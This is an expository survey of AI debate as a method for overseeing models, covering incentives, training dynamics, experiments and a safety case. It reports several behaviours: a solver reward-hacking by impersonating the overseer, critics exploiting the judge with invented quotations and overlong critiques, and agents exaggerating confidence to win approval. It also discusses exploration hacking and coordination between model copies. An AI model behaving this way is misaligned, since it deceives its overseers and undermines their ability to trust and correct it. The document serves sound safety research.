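Rewards for honest reports also have to outweigh what the agent gains from the decision that follows. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that state their confidence before acting and get approval only if that confidence is high enough. A scoring rule rewards accurate confidence, but the agent also gains from approval.

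Suppose a coding agent is 80% sure that a change is correct, and the overseer approves changes at 90%. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, claiming 90% lowers the agent's score by 0.1² = 0.01 points on average, so the agent exaggerates if approval is worth more than that. If approval is worth 1 point, the overseer can multiply the score by 100 to deter agents that are less than 80% sure. But an agent that is 85% sure would lose only 0.25 points on average by claiming 90%, so it would still exaggerate. A larger multiplier narrows the range of confidence levels at which agents exaggerate but never eliminates it.

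When the chance of approval rises in proportion to stated confidence, every agent exaggerates except those already at the top of the scale. If approval is worth 0.1 points and the score has weight 1, the exaggeration is 0.1/2, or five percentage points. Halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of observations the overseer needs to detect it. Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions in 540 experimental configurations, selecting the highest-scoring of several model outputs. All five hypotheses held, and results were similar in two other model families.

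The peer scores of Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting what the agent gains from the decision, but the overseer then has to know how much each type of agent gains. Lovén and colleagues suggest separating the roles, so that the agent reporting the confidence doesn't benefit from approval. But if the two agents are copies of one model, the reporting agent may want the approval as much as the agent that benefits.

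## Whether training arrives at the truthful equilibrium

A uniqueness theorem shows where play can settle, not whether training will bring the agents there. The game of the hidden error has only one equilibrium, in which the hider and the inspector both pick a half of the argument by coin toss. Let u be how much more often the hider picks the first half than the second, as a share of all debates, and let v be the same figure for the inspector. The inspector then averages uv points and the hider −uv. Gradient training moves each strategy a little in whichever direction would currently raise that agent's reward. With a step size of 0.1, each step gives

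new u = u − 0.1v and new v = v + 0.1u

The inspector adjusts to match the hider's latest habit while the hider adjusts to avoid the inspector's, so the two circle the equilibrium. Each step also takes them about 0.5% further from it, so after 100 steps they are about 1.6 times as far away as at the start.

Training can also stall. In the four-cell game, a truthful report always earns one point more than a false one. An agent that never reports truthfully can't learn this, and one that does so in only 0.1% of debates learns it slowly because it rarely experiences the difference. Under a standard form of gradient training with small steps, an agent that starts at 0.1% needs about 76 times as many steps to become truthful half the time as one that starts at 10%.

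A third possibility is that training gets stuck at a local optimum. A coder may have a false answer and a well-practised argument for it. Switching to the true answer with a new argument would earn one more point, but changing only the answer or only the argument would lose a point. The lie is not part of a Nash equilibrium, but training that changes one thing at a time will keep it. Noise makes these problems worse when the reward for honesty is as small as in the prover-estimator example, where it is 1/256 of a point.

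### What theory guarantees about learning

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), Chen, Chen and colleagues studied learning in games with too many possible statements to list. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. If both agents in a zero-sum game keep their average regret small, their average play over time comes close to an equilibrium. This result does not determine which equilibrium they approach, so the overseer still needs a theorem that every equilibrium is truthful.

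The guarantee covers the average of all the strategies used during training, but a developer normally releases the last version of a model. Agents can keep cycling through strategies while their average settles on the coin toss, so the last version may be far from that average.

In the learning method, each agent repeatedly picks the strategy that would have earned the most so far, after adding random noise to every strategy's total. Without noise, the inspector always looks where most errors have occurred, so the hider can predict its choice and beat it every time. With noise, an agent's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(T ln N), where N is the number of strategies, so its average regret shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / T).

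For a single statement of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693. Ignoring constants, the agents need about 69,000 rounds to reduce average regret to 0.1 points. They need more than 400 billion rounds to reach the tolerance of 0.00004 points in the prover-estimator example.

Even this calculation assumes an oracle, a procedure that finds the best strategy among all 2^1000 in a single step, with the noise included. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that an oracle for exact best replies, without noise, is not enough for efficient learning in general. A language model trained by gradients is not known to act as either kind of oracle. The calculation also treats a strategy as one statement. If a strategy includes a reply to every possible statement by the opponent, ln N itself becomes so large that the bound is useless.

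The paper's experiment involved no training, so it did not test convergence. GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading questions, and adding randomness to the debaters' choices and to the scores they saw helped the overseer choose the right answer more often.

### Training prover-estimator debate

In the theorem for prover-estimator debate, the prover commits first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator whose replies are close to the best possible. Guan and Hou used such a schedule in *When Debate Fails* (2026), which reports what they describe as the first end-to-end trial of the protocol.

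The prover defended an answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage. Larger commercial models acted as the overseer and judged the final sub-claims by majority vote. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

Neither agent improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of its starting version, stayed almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better, with prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator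 gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou's measurements do not support their conclusion that the agents converged to degenerate strategies or uninformative equilibria, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The prover hardly changed. Their schedule gives it only 20 updates in 100 iterations, and they acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

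The agents were also not at an equilibrium of the protocol. When the estimator says 50%, a prover that knows whether a final sub-claim is true can gain half a point by disputing the estimate. The prover in the experiment had this incentive but failed to find or learn the strategy.

The training also differed from the game in the theorem because the estimator learned from the accuracy of its forecasts, not from the points it lost to the prover, so the rewards were not zero-sum. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and did not test obfuscated arguments. Their result still suggests that correct incentives are not enough when the agents cannot produce coherent sub-claims or sensible estimates.

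One proposal is to train the estimator first on a fixed set of good sub-claims, then the prover against a frozen estimator, and then both together. This would help distinguish a failure to learn from a fault in the incentives. If a capable prover cannot improve even against the frozen estimator, cycling is not the cause.

### Debate training with stronger models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success with a simpler game. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the rewards. A solver answers a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and an overseer votes eight times on whether the answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is the remaining share. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles, while the overseer was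 a weaker model that stayed fixed during training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Overseer without a critic | 72.6% |
| Overseer with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on true answers. It helped more later in training, keeping the overseer's verdicts reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the overseer, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution.

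Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by having each agent play against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. Agents at an equilibrium would show this pattern, but so would agents stuck at a local optimum.

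The critic in this game would not be truthful even at an equilibrium, because it gets more reward whenever the overseer rejects a solution. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it had learned to quibble over the wording of problems. As in other debates with assigned sides, the verdict may be correct, but the overseer can't expect both agents to be honest.

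Without a word limit, the critic also distorted the verdict, winning on almost every problem because the overseer favoured long critiques. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach agents to exploit the overseer unless the rules restrict them.

The problem was worse with a weaker overseer, which often accepted quotations the critic had invented. Giving the solver a rebuttal brought its accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger overseer and no rebuttal. But the solver also used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, so the improvement did not come from honest exchanges.

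In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is some evidence that the starting point need not determine the result, although an instruction is easier to overcome than a habit learned in training.

Other recent results are mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and others (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the overseer with spurious objections. Gould and others (2026) imitated training by generating several critiques and keeping the most successful one. Adding a critic helped, but optimising it this way added little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training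 helps only when the critic is better than the overseer at telling right answers from wrong ones.

None of these experiments directly tests a uniqueness theorem. Guan and Hou trained agents on a protocol that has such a theorem, but the agents barely learned. Kenton and colleagues' agents did learn, but in a game that the theorems for recursive debate do not cover.

### Reading success from the prover's payoff

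A developer usually cannot check the answers directly, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose judging prover-estimator training by the prover's average payoff. If the estimator plays within α points of its best reply, their soundness theorem gives

share of correct answers ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (average payoff − η − α)

where η is the theorem's small allowance for the estimator's limited computing power. In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and three splits, this is why a payoff of 0.0035 implied that at least 87% of the answers were correct. A payoff near zero may mean that the prover is dishonest, that it has only fragile arguments for true answers or, as in Guan and Hou's experiment, that it has not learned to play.

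A payoff that is too high is also a bad sign. A nearly optimal estimator would keep the prover's payoff below about 0.004 points even if every answer were correct. But if the estimator always gives 50%, the prover can pass over the intermediate checks, steer the debate to a final sub-claim whose truth it knows, and gain half a point there. It then averages about 0.502 points whether its answer to the main question is right or wrong, so a developer can't use this payoff to judge whether the answers are correct.

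Mistakes by the overseer can produce a false reading even within the expected range. A full point wrongly awarded in one debate out of 256 gives the prover as much reward as answering every question correctly. This is a practical concern, since Kenton and colleagues' solver without a critic gained reward while its accuracy fell.

The developer can test the estimator by freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator. If the prover's payoff then drops, the estimator was not close to its best reply and the earlier payoff was misleading. If the payoff stays the same, that is some evidence that the estimator was close to its best reply, but it may instead be stuck or deliberately avoiding better strategies. Checking a sample of main answers with slower, more reliable methods would help reveal the overseer's mistakes.

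### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and their safety case depends on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence they propose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that suitable models exist, diminishing returns from training, and evidence that the agents have tried the best strategies | No one knows how to get robust evidence of the last kind |
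| In every such equilibrium, the error rate is low | A theorem about the protocol and trials of human judgement | People may make systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on the agent's real work | The work may change faster than the training |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the agent can do, and an analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Errors may be coordinated |

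The first claim refers to a global equilibrium, where no other model that the developer could have trained would do much better in either role. Diminishing returns are evidence only of a local equilibrium, where no small change to either model would help it. Buhl and colleagues admit that they have no good evidence against local optima, but they consider exploration hacking the greater danger. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

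UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published the sketch on a forum, where one commenter doubted that anyone could rule out exploration hacking in general. For example, a model might know a password that the overseer could check but that training would almost never find by trial and error. Making the model reveal all such knowledge seemed to the commenter almost as hard as aligning it. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so a developer would not know when they were good enough.

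This objection is strong against a guarantee that covers every secret a model might hold. A developer could make a narrower claim about one protocol and a limited set of questions, but would still have to show that the agents have tried every important winning strategy.

The second claim requires good enough human input. Random mistakes should average out over a long training run, but agents can learn to exploit systematic ones. Another forum commenter expected superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the overseer instead of explaining difficult truths. One of the sketch's defenders replied that recursive debate should make honest debaters more likely to win, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency. The defender was unsure whether this would work.

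Experiments by Carro and colleagues show that human input may be far from good enough. They asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser did not improve it. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

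In the report-and-check model with zero-sum rewards, an overseer that is right 57.6% of the time is good enough, but only if it is right more than half the time on every kind of question the agents can tell apart. The 57.6% figure is an average over ten topics, so it does not establish that. The debaters in this study had also not been trained to win debates, so the results do not show how well people would judge agents that had learned to exploit human mistakes.

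The fourth claim is needed because errors can cluster even when the average error rate is low, and an agent that can save up its errors could make many in a single run. Buhl and colleagues therefore keep the agent in an offline data centre, reset it between runs and retrain it continually, but they acknowledge that copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating.

Holland and colleagues point out that truthful play does not rule out other aims, so even an agent that satisfies all four claims may have them.
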